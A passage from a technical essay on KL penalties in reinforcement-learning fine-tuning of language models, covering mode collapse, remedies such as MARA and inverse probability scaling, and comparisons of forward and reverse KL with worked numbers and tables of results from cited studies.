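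Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that maximising reward without the KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while generative distributional control works about as well as KL-penalised training. That method minimises a divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. This supports the view that the choice of target matters more than the choice of algorithm. It is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, which optimises the same objective well once the penalty is part of the reward. The Bayesian reading also does not explain how to set β, because Bayes' rule does not determine how strongly one point of reward should count as evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little help in choosing such settings.

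A more basic objection is that the posterior may not be what anyone wants. For someone who asks for the shortest path through a maze, a distribution over fairly short paths is worse than the shortest one. Someone who wants ten different story ideas can reward a set of ten for being different from one another. Staying close to a model of web text is a less direct way to get different ideas, and it yields only as much variety as that model already had. According to this objection, anyone who values diversity should put it in the reward, and the KL penalty is a stopgap used because nobody has properly specified the objective.

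The main reply is that rewards are incomplete, and the reference model contains information they lack. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only whether a continuation was positive or descriptive, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. A reward for diversity would be incomplete too. If it used embedding distance, a policy could score well by producing ten unrelated pieces of nonsense. The objection is strongest when someone can specify and check the desired variety, as with a request for different proofs of a theorem. When that variety is hard to specify, the reference model's distribution is a reasonable default, provided it was varied to begin with.

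### From tokens to responses

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is a sum over more texts than any computer could list. It breaks down into manageable parts because the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities. The logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) is therefore a sum with one term per token. Averaging each term over the policy's choice of that token gives an ordinary KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write the result, known as the chain rule, as

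KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_t E[ KL(π(· | x, y_<t) || π_ref(· | x, y_<t)) ]

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t and the average E runs over text written by the policy. The end marker counts as a token, so the rule also covers responses of different lengths.

The KL penalty is averaged over text the policy writes, so a difference from the reference model counts less where the policy rarely goes. Suppose the first token is A or B, and the reference model chooses them evenly while the policy chooses A 90% of the time. That choice contributes 0.37 nats. If the two models agree on everything after A but differ by 2 nats after B, the total is 0.37 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.57 nats, because the policy writes B only a tenth of the time. Training can reduce the 0.2 nats that come from the text after B by bringing that text closer to the reference model, or by writing B less often. *EMA Policy Gradient*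 (2026) shows that a penalty on whole responses does both, because it counts the divergence of all later tokens against each token, whereas a penalty that treats tokens separately has only the first effect.

An average divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over 500 tokens. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 2.5 points, which outweighs a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Correctness requires far less divergence. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, keeping only its correct responses gives a distribution 0.69 nats away from it. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is 6.9 nats. A policy at 25 nats must therefore have changed much besides the share of correct answers. Shorter texts leave less room for such changes. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats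 for positive ones, which is 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens.

An even 0.05 nats per token is a simplification. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using solutions to competition mathematics problems that the trained models had written. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but is symmetric and cannot exceed 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, a method with no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for another model, SimpleRL. The changes were largest near the start of a response, where the model settles on an approach. When the team replaced a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices, accuracy fell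 back to the original level. A total of 25 nats could therefore come from 25 tokens at one nat each, and a per-token average would not show how much those few tokens matter.

The chain rule also applies to kinds of response. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) groups texts by the action that a program reads from them and splits the divergence accordingly:

KL over responses = KL over kinds + average KL within each kind

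If every text of a kind earns the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference model's wording within each kind and changes only the shares of the kinds. The split also explains why a policy can keep its variety despite a large total divergence, or lose variety with a small one. The reference model solves the quadratic equation by factoring with probability 0.3 and by the formula with probability 0.2. A policy that always factors, but words the steps as the reference model does, diverges by log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. The filtered model, which keeps both methods, diverges by 0.69 nats. Losing an entire method adds only about half a nat, which would be hard to notice in a total of 25 nats that comes mostly from wording.

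All of this assumes that the policy chooses every token. An agent's transcript also contains search results or program output, which the policy does not choose. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the optimal policy for this case by working backwards from the last action. At each step, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for an action by exp(Q/β) and normalises, where Q is the average penalised score still to come after that action. The probabilities of the environment's replies do not change.

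### Limits on weights and activations

A developer could instead limit how far the weights move or how much the network's internal activations change. These limits are often easier to compute, but they don't directly measure how much the probabilities of responses change. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves the probability of every response the same. Conversely, a slight change in the weights can shift many token probabilities a little, which can add up to a large change in the probability of a long response.

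Entesari and colleagues analyse this mismatch for steering vectors, which are numbers added to a frozen model's activations to change its behaviour. They add the vectors just before the layer that computes the token scores. For small changes, the KL divergence at one token is about half the variance of the resulting score changes, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Raising both by 0.1 gives zero, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If one token has probability 0.999 instead, the first change gives only 0.00002 nats. A penalty on the size of the score changes would be the same in all three cases.

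Low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This limits which policies training can reach, but it does not penalize reachable policies for being far from the reference model, so the KL penalty remains a separate choice. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* (2023) reports RLHF training using low-rank adaptation with and without the penalty.

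## When the penalised objective itself favours collapse

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the penalised objective can itself cause collapse. At common settings, its target distribution puts nearly all the probability on one response or a few. A perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would therefore collapse too, although people often blame collapse on too little exploration or on training that stops short of the best policy.

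Their analysis uses the target's odds between two responses, which equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). They call a target multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability. A target can fail to be multimodal because good responses have slightly different rewards, or because the reference model heavily favours some of them.

### Small gaps in reward

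If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the target favours the one with the higher reward by 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1.

Reward models fitted to human comparisons can produce larger gaps. A gap of two points means labellers should pick the better response 88% of the time, which is odds of 7.4 to 1. At β = 1 the target has the same odds. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 485 million to 1, even though roughly one labeller in eight would choose the other response.

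*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. A response that is 10⁴³ times less likely than another still has a nonzero probability, but nobody will ever sample it.

A larger β keeps more of the good responses but also more of the bad ones. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a distribution over 100 tokens, a small β left only the token with the highest reward. A large β covered the good tokens better, though still unevenly, and left more probability on poor ones.

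When the reference probabilities also differ, β determines which response is more likely under the target. In another of their simulations, one good response has a reward of 0.75 and another has 1.0, but the reference model favours the first by about 6.7 to 1. The two are equally likely under the target when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of those odds, or 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. At β = 0.01, the target favours the response with the higher reward by about ten billion to one.

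### Equal rewards and rare answers

With verifiable rewards, all correct responses usually get the same reward, so their relative probabilities in the target distribution are the same as in the reference model at every β. Lowering β therefore does not make a rare correct method more likely relative to a common one.

This is better described as a failure to diversify than as collapse, the term GX-Chen and colleagues apply to it. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 15% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. The filtered model keeps the same 15-to-1 ratio between the methods, using the common one 94% of the time and the rare one 6%. Because the rare method is now six times as frequent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 64%.

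With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the target multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β) on every problem, so its pass@k is at least as high as the reference model's for every k. Dymetman cites several studies in which pass@k at large k fell after reinforcement learning, sometimes below the base model's. This target cannot explain those falls, so they must have another cause, such as the model's limits or the training process.

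Still, keeping the reference odds is a poor result when those odds were bad. A chemist looking for new molecules, for example, wants the good candidates that the reference model rarely produces.

### Raters' preference for typical text

When rewards come from people, equally good responses may not receive equal rewards. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, annotators' tendency to favour familiar text. They base the idea on findings in cognitive psychology and confirm the bias in preference datasets. As Skobelev and colleagues summarise the result, annotators tend to favour the response that is more likely under a base model, even when both responses are equally correct. A reward model that fits these annotators perfectly will have the same bias, and collecting more of the same comparisons won't remove it.

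A simple model of the bias adds a term to the reward. Let q(y) be the response's real quality, and let α be the number of reward points that raters give for each unit of log-probability:

r(y) = q(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Putting this reward into the formula for the target gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β) / Z

The bias raises the reference distribution to a power above 1, which makes common responses even more common. Suppose two equally good responses have reference odds of 2 to 1, and α is 0.1. At β = 0.1, the power is 2 and the odds become 4 to 1. At β = 0.01, the power is 11 and the odds become 2,048 to 1. A biased reward narrows the choice among equally good responses as β falls, whereas an automatic check does not.

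α may partly reflect a preference for better writing rather than bias, in which case the formula overstates the harm. Clear and fluent text also tends to be more probable, and two responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity.

Zhang and colleagues change the prompt instead of the training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several responses together with their probabilities. This can help because even a very typical list of jokes contains different jokes, whereas repeated requests for one joke can produce the same joke each time. But the stated probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for many answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers per request, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with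 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 94%.

### Raising the reward of rare good responses

An entropy bonus would also make the odds more even. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding η times the entropy to the penalised objective raises the reference distribution to the power β/(β + η), which is below 1. If η equals β, odds of 15 to 1 between equally rewarded responses shrink to about 3.9 to 1. But the bonus also flattens the distribution over bad responses. Each of the great many nonsense strings with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ would count as though it had e⁻⁵⁰.

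Their own remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), evens out only the good responses. The developer sets a reward threshold τ and picks an anchor z, the response with the highest reference probability among those that reach the threshold. Training then uses an adjusted reward:

R̄(y) = R(y) if R(y) < τ

R̄(y) = R(z) + β log (π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)) if R(y) ≥ τ

A good response that is rare under the reference model thus gets a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than the anchor. In the two-method example, the common method is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the rare method's reward rises by 0.1 × log 15 ≈ 0.27, to 1.27. The target multiplies the rare method's reference probability by exp(1.27/0.1), which exactly offsets the factor of 15, so each method ends at almost 50%. Every response above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus its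 own bonus, so differences in their original rewards, including any typicality bias, no longer affect the target.

For the standard reverse-KL penalty, a program can get the same result by giving every good response the anchor's reward, R(z), and replacing π_ref(y) with π_ref(z) in its penalty. *SAGE* (ICML 2026) reshapes the reference model instead of the reward, using signals such as the model's uncertainty during reasoning, so that the penalty favours the dominant strategies less.

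MARA's target has drawbacks for long texts. It spreads probability evenly over individual responses, regardless of how they group into kinds, so a method with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a hundred times as much probability as a method with ten. MARA also removes the penalty's preference for natural wording among responses that pass the threshold. A correct proof followed by irrelevant words gets a larger bonus than the proof alone, unless the reward model or checker gives it a lower score for the extra words. Without a length limit, there could be infinitely many such texts, and no distribution can be even over all of them.

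The incentive to diversify also shrinks with β. A policy that always gives one of two equally likely targets scores β log 2 below the maximum. This shortfall is 0.07 points at β = 0.1 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001, and the latter is small compared with the noise in most training signals.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Any correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary penalty collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often. MARA can therefore prevent collapse, but the ordinary target does not fully explain why the other runs collapsed. That target would have kept the starting model's odds between 1 and 2, yet most runs settled on 1,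 which the starting model preferred. A run that settled on 2 moved against those odds.

The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions, using rewards from a reward model. The researchers compared MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which score each response against others for the same prompt. They then measured ten responses to each question in a new set. In the table, the second reward comes from a different reward model on these new questions, and the last column counts distinct kinds of response.

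| Training | Reward in training | Reward on new questions | Word-sequence variety | Embedding distance | Distinct kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

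MARA increased the variety of wording, as its target would suggest, but embedding distance stayed below the untrained model's. With the usual reverse-KL penalty, MARA's gain in distinct kinds over RLOO was 0.26, about one standard error. The forward-KL version gained 0.74, which is more convincing.

In the third test, a chemical language model wrote molecules as strings, and the researchers counted the distinct high-scoring molecules it found in 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found 6,834, compared with 6,569 for the established method REINVENT. With a stricter cut-off, the counts were 1,796 and 1,614, but the REINVENT runs had a standard deviation of 407. When the researchers doubled a setting that scales the reward, REINVENT found more molecules in three of the four comparisons. REINVENT's molecules also scored higher on a measure of structural diversity in one comparison,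 at 67 against 59. MARA found somewhat more molecules at some settings, but they were not clearly more diverse.

### When the model cannot represent the target

A good target doesn't help much if the model cannot represent it. To follow the filtered model exactly, a policy has to multiply each token's reference probability by

P(correct | text including this token) / P(correct | text before it)

Both probabilities apply when the reference model writes the rest of the response. The policy must therefore account, at every token, for how likely the reference model is to finish correctly from there. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some models and simple checks, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered distribution. Memorising one correct answer is much easier, since the policy only has to make each token of that answer nearly certain.

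If training can't reach the filtered model, it has to settle on one of the remaining policies. Dymetman compares two such policies on the prompt with five possible responses, three of them correct. The broad policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct responses, with probabilities (0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042). The narrow policy is correct 98% of the time but gives the third response 88% of the time, with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01). The effective number of responses here is 1 divided by the collision probability.

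| Policy | Accuracy | Effective number of responses | KL(policy \|\| reference), nats | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.93 | 3.2 | 0.441 | 0.886 | 0.908 |
| Narrow | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.223 | 0.858 | 0.919 |

The scores are equal when β times the difference in KL divergence equals the difference in accuracy, so the crossover is at

β = (0.98 − 0.93) / (1.223 − 0.441) ≈ 0.064

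Below this value, the penalised objective favours the narrow policy, because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh its greater distance from the reference model. The filtered model would score higher than both policies at β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, but it is not available. A smaller β therefore brings the target closer to the filtered model but makes a limited policy more likely to collapse.

Dymetman tested this with a model small enough for exact calculation. It generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. There are 27 sequences, nine of them correct, and the base model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy's choice of last token can depend only on the middle token, not the first. At β = 0.5, the best policy that gradient ascent found still spread its output over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its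 probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. Under the filtered model, the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 have a combined probability of about 49%.

The policy's limits explain why it fell to three sequences, but not why it fell to one. It can be right every time only if the middle token determines the first, so it can use at most one sequence for each middle token. A policy that keeps 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions is just as accurate as one that always writes 000 and is closer to the base model, so it scores higher at every positive β. Gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman saw a similar failure at small β, where even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed under gradient ascent. Starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

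Dymetman also found policies of the same limited type that were much closer to the filtered model overall. However, the one with the lowest KL(filtered model || policy) was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. In this example, the more varied policy gives many more wrong answers, so a user who needs correct ones might prefer the narrow policy. Large language models are far less limited, but they must use one set of weights for many prompts. Dymetman predicts qualitatively that such models will collapse at small β, but offers no formal guarantee.

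### Feedback from frequent outcomes

Training can also narrow the distribution on its way to the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study outcomes, such as final answers, that a policy can reach by many different texts. They assume that the policy chooses outcomes through a softmax and that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, with no penalty. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p, the log-odds then change at the rate

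d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Because each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, a frequent outcome gets a larger push than a rare one with the same reward.

Suppose correct answers A and B have probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and a wrong answer has 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. But the push is 0.20 for A and only 0.04 for B, so their odds, initially 5 to 1, begin to grow. Solving the equations gives odds of 17 to 1 when the error rate has fallen to 4%, and 33 to 1 at 1%. The filtered model would keep the odds at 5 to 1. This process could help explain why the runs with prompts for a 1 or a 2 ended with a single number.

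Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call this collapse inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm or KL penalty. The natural policy gradient is an update rule that changes each outcome's softmax score by its advantage alone, so equally rewarded outcomes would keep their odds. A KL penalty also counteracts collapse, because it replaces the reward with r − β log(π/π_ref), which falls as a response becomes more common than it was under the reference model. If A and B have moved from 5 to 1 to 17 to 1, A's penalised reward is lower than B's by β log(17/5), or 1.2β, which pulls the odds back towards 5 to 1. The difference is 0.12 points at β = 0.1 but only 0.0012 at β = 0.001. Random variation in the sampled responses may easily hide such a small difference, and it can cause collapse by itself.

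To remove the feedback, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. Their version of GRPO estimates that probability from a group of responses to the same prompt. If A appears 12 times in a group of 16 and B appears twice, a reward of 1 becomes 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 for each A and 1/0.125 = 8 for each B. The total reward is then 16 for both outcomes.

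Without a KL penalty, this method makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would get 53% and 47%, so a small gap in reward no longer produces a large gap in probability. But poor outcomes also keep some probability. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the best one gets only 9%. The method works best when wrong answers get zero reward and a program can check whether two texts reach the same outcome.

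The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, using a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. They measured the share of all valid solutions that appeared among the trained model's samples. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised this share from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on finding logical rules. These gains are much larger than MARA's on creative questions, but the puzzles have clearly defined outcomes that a program can count. The results also depended on group size. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, with the same lower limit on estimated probabilities, the share was 18% for groups of 4, 44% for groups of 16 and 26% for groups of 32.

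Their molecule results are harder to interpret because the REINVENT baseline was weak. On the harder task, REINVENT found one high-scoring molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while inverse probability scaling found 1,478. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 molecules on a task with the same name and cut-off. The two studies must have used different set-ups, so much of the apparent gain may be due to the weak baseline.

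## Forward KL, reverse KL and other distances

Some researchers blame mode collapse on the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty. They cite a common rule that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and settles on one peak, while forward KL is "mass-covering" and spreads over all the peaks. The rule holds for a model that cannot represent its target. Suppose the target assigns probability 0.499 to each of two good responses, A and B, and 0.002 to nonsense, and the model can follow only one of two policies.

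| Policy | A | B | Nonsense | KL(policy \|\| target), nats | KL(target \|\| policy), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Broad | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.81 | 0.50 |

The narrow policy has the lower reverse KL, but the broad policy has the lower forward KL, even though it writes nonsense 40% of the time. If the model could match the target exactly, doing so would make both divergences zero, and the choice between them would not affect the best policy.

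### Penalty and target

The rule concerns the distance from a policy to the distribution it should match. A KL penalty instead measures the distance to the reference model, which the policy has to move away from to earn more reward. The two distances are easy to confuse because the standard objective uses reverse KL as the penalty, and maximising that objective also minimises reverse KL to the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the choice of penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises.

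The reverse-KL penalty, KL(policy || reference), is lowest when the policy matches the reference model, with all its variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is therefore wrong to argue that the penalty's mode-seeking nature forces the policy towards a single solution. The argument works better for the distance to the target, because a policy that cannot match the target may end up as a narrow approximation of it, as the policies in Dymetman's three-token experiment did.

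The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence hardly matters while the policy is close to the reference. With a reference of (0.5, 0.5) and a policy of (0.55, 0.45), both divergences are about 0.005 nats, whereas the earlier policy of (0.9, 0.1) gave two clearly different values. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) compares the two divergences as penalties that keep each update close to the previous policy, where the difference is small for the same reason.

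The rule can also mislead people about forgetting, because a forward KL protects an ability only if the distribution it covers includes that ability. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL to its training data, yet it can preserve old abilities less well than reinforcement learning does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if the data cover only the new task, fitting them can take probability away from old abilities, while reinforcement learning can shift the responses for the new task and leave the others alone.

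### The best policy under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) log (π_ref(y) / π(y))

Adding a little probability to response y changes this score at the rate r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). As with the reverse-KL penalty, this rate must be the same for every response at the optimum. Calling the common rate λ and solving for π gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

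where λ is greater than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with five responses, three of them correct, the reference model is correct half the time. At β = 0.1, the condition is 0.05/(λ − 1) + 0.05/λ = 1, so λ is about 1.052 and correct responses get 95.2% of the probability. The table compares this share with the one under a reverse-KL penalty.

| β | Correct, reverse-KL penalty | Correct, forward-KL penalty |
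|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 95.2% |
| 0.01 | over 99.999% | 99.5% |

Responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their probabilities stay in the same ratio as under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the three correct responses get 19%, 42% and 34%, which keeps the reference proportions of 20 to 44 to 36. A forward-KL penalty is therefore no better than a reverse-KL penalty at making a rare correct method common, and GX-Chen and colleagues criticise both for this.

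The two penalties differ more when rewards are unequal. For the three equally likely responses that score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, the reverse-KL target at β = 0.001 puts almost all the probability on the first. The forward-KL target gives them 95%, 3% and 2%, so the other two would still appear among a few dozen samples. To give the better of two equally likely responses 99% of the probability, the reward gap must be 4.6β under reverse KL and about 50β under forward KL. Small errors in the reward therefore distort the forward-KL target less, but a large enough gap still makes it narrow. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that any fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty allows concentration at some reward gap.

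For the same reason, forward KL also makes wrong answers harder to eliminate. Their share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. The filtered model gives wrong answers zero probability, so its forward-KL penalty is infinite.

Maximising this objective does not minimise the forward KL to the target, either. If ρ(y) is the policy's probability for a response divided by the target's, a policy's score falls below the maximum by

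β Σ π_ref(y) [ρ(y) − 1 − log ρ(y)]

This quantity grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that the reference model can produce approaches zero, so it heavily penalizes collapse. It differs from both KL divergences. At β = 0.1, a policy that gives each response except the second a probability of one in a million scores 0.08 under the forward penalty (maximum 0.87) and 0.85 under the reverse penalty (maximum 0.93). A forward penalty therefore discourages complete collapse much more strongly.

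Minimising KL(reference || policy) requires responses from the reference model, which a program can generate and store before training begins. The policy affects this divergence only through the average of log π(y) over those responses, so minimising it is the same as supervised training on them.

### Rehearsing stored answers

Li and colleagues built their method, DPH-RL, on this idea. Before training, the model attempts each question eight times. Questions it nearly always gets right go into a rehearsal set, with a threshold of six correct attempts for Llama models and seven for Qwen models. The method then samples one more answer to each of these questions and stores it if it is correct. During training, the hard questions use only a reward, and the rehearsal questions use only a penalty for divergence from the original model, computed on the stored answers. One version measures this divergence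 with forward KL, and another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries, using questions from the BIRD dataset. They tested it on BIRD, the SQL dataset Spider and six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of questions solved. The mathematics column averages pass@8, pass@16 or pass@64, depending on the set.

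| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL, stored answers | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, stored answers | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

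On BIRD, forward and reverse KL have almost the same pass@16, and both are below the untrained model. The large differences are on Spider and mathematics, which the training did not include, so these results are stronger evidence about forgetting than about collapse on the trained task. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty still solved only about 85% of the problems the original model could solve.

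The results on mathematics also depended on the model. For Llama, the average pass@k over seven test sets fell from 55.1 to 51.8 without a penalty and to 49.6 with reverse KL, but only to 54.4 with forward KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model, it rose from 65.4 to about 68 with GRPO, DAPO or reverse KL, to 70.4 with forward KL, and to 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon.

A smaller experiment measured variety more directly. The researchers prepared a model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles, then sampled 32 answers per question after further training. With a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture. At a small β, the reverse-KL optimum gives each style a share proportional to its original frequency times its accuracy, so the optimum does not explain this collapse.

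The forward-KL and reverse-KL runs also differ in more than the direction of the KL. The reverse-KL run applied its penalty to all 8,958 training questions, using the policy's own answers. DPH-RL applied its penalty to only 2,248 of them, using stored correct answers, and left the other 6,710 without one. Its advantage could come from the choice of questions or from the use of correct answers.

A better test of direction compares forward KL with three divergences that lie between it and reverse KL, all applied to the same kind of stored answers with the same weight. Pass@16 rose as the divergence got closer to forward KL, from 80.1 to 82.5, 83.6 and 85.7 on Spider, and from 69.1 to 69.8, 70.4 and 71.6 on BIRD. Direction therefore seems to matter, but part of the effect may be a difference in strength, because forward KL raises every stored answer with the same force however unlikely it has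 become, while the others lose their force as the answer becomes improbable. Increasing the weight of a Jensen–Shannon term from 0.01 to 0.2 also raised pass@16 on Spider, from 80.8 to 84.1.

Rehearsing more questions raised pass@16 on BIRD but lowered accuracy with one answer. When the researchers used the whole dataset for both reward and rehearsal, pass@16 reached 76.6%, the only result above the untrained model's 75.0%, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, below that of ordinary GRPO. When they rehearsed only the 692 questions that the model had solved in all eight attempts, pass@16 was 73.5% and accuracy with one answer was 61.4%.

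### Evidence for reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. Their method penalizes each token for the divergence of later tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 problems with each direction of KL. When both directions used the same type of estimate, reverse KL had higher pass@16 on five of six test sets.

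| Training | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 52.8 | 38.8 | 36.0 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Forward KL | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

The average is 52.4 for reverse KL, 47.8 for forward KL and 49.5 without a penalty. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. But the result is sensitive to details of the training. When they subtracted an estimated average from the penalty, reverse KL's lead shrank to 1.5 points. On AIME25, where forward KL had originally scored higher, reverse KL then scored 19.9 and forward KL 10.5.

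Their forward KL also differs from the one in DPH-RL. The program samples tokens from the policy and weights each by the ratio of the reference probability to the policy's, so it rarely samples tokens the policy has abandoned. Suppose the reference model chooses evenly between two opening tokens and the policy gives the second a probability of one in a million. The true forward KL at that position is 6.2 nats, but the estimate is 0.15 whenever the program draws the first token. The estimate is right on average only because the second token, drawn about once in a million times, gives an enormous value. In practice, a stored answer can bring back a method the policy has lost, but this penalty cannot.

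Two further studies suggest that the outcome depends on more than the direction of the KL divergence. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) uses a modified copy of the current policy as the reference and finds that forward KL clearly outperforms reverse KL. Huang and colleagues added either an ordinary KL penalty or a Jensen–Shannon penalty to GRPO. Across two Qwen models and four test sets, the KL version was more accurate in five of eight comparisons. The accuracy of both versions later dropped suddenly during long training.

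The most plausible explanation for the conflict is that rehearsing correct answers prevents forgetting and researchers have credited much of this benefit to the direction of the KL. An experiment could separate the effects of rehearsal and KL direction by training four versions of one model, applying forward or reverse KL to either stored reference answers or the policy's own answers. All four would need the same questions, with penalty strengths chosen to give the same pass@1. If the benefit came from rehearsal, the two versions with stored answers should forget less than the other two. The experiment would also need to measure variety among correct answers, which pass@k does not.

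### Matching a target directly

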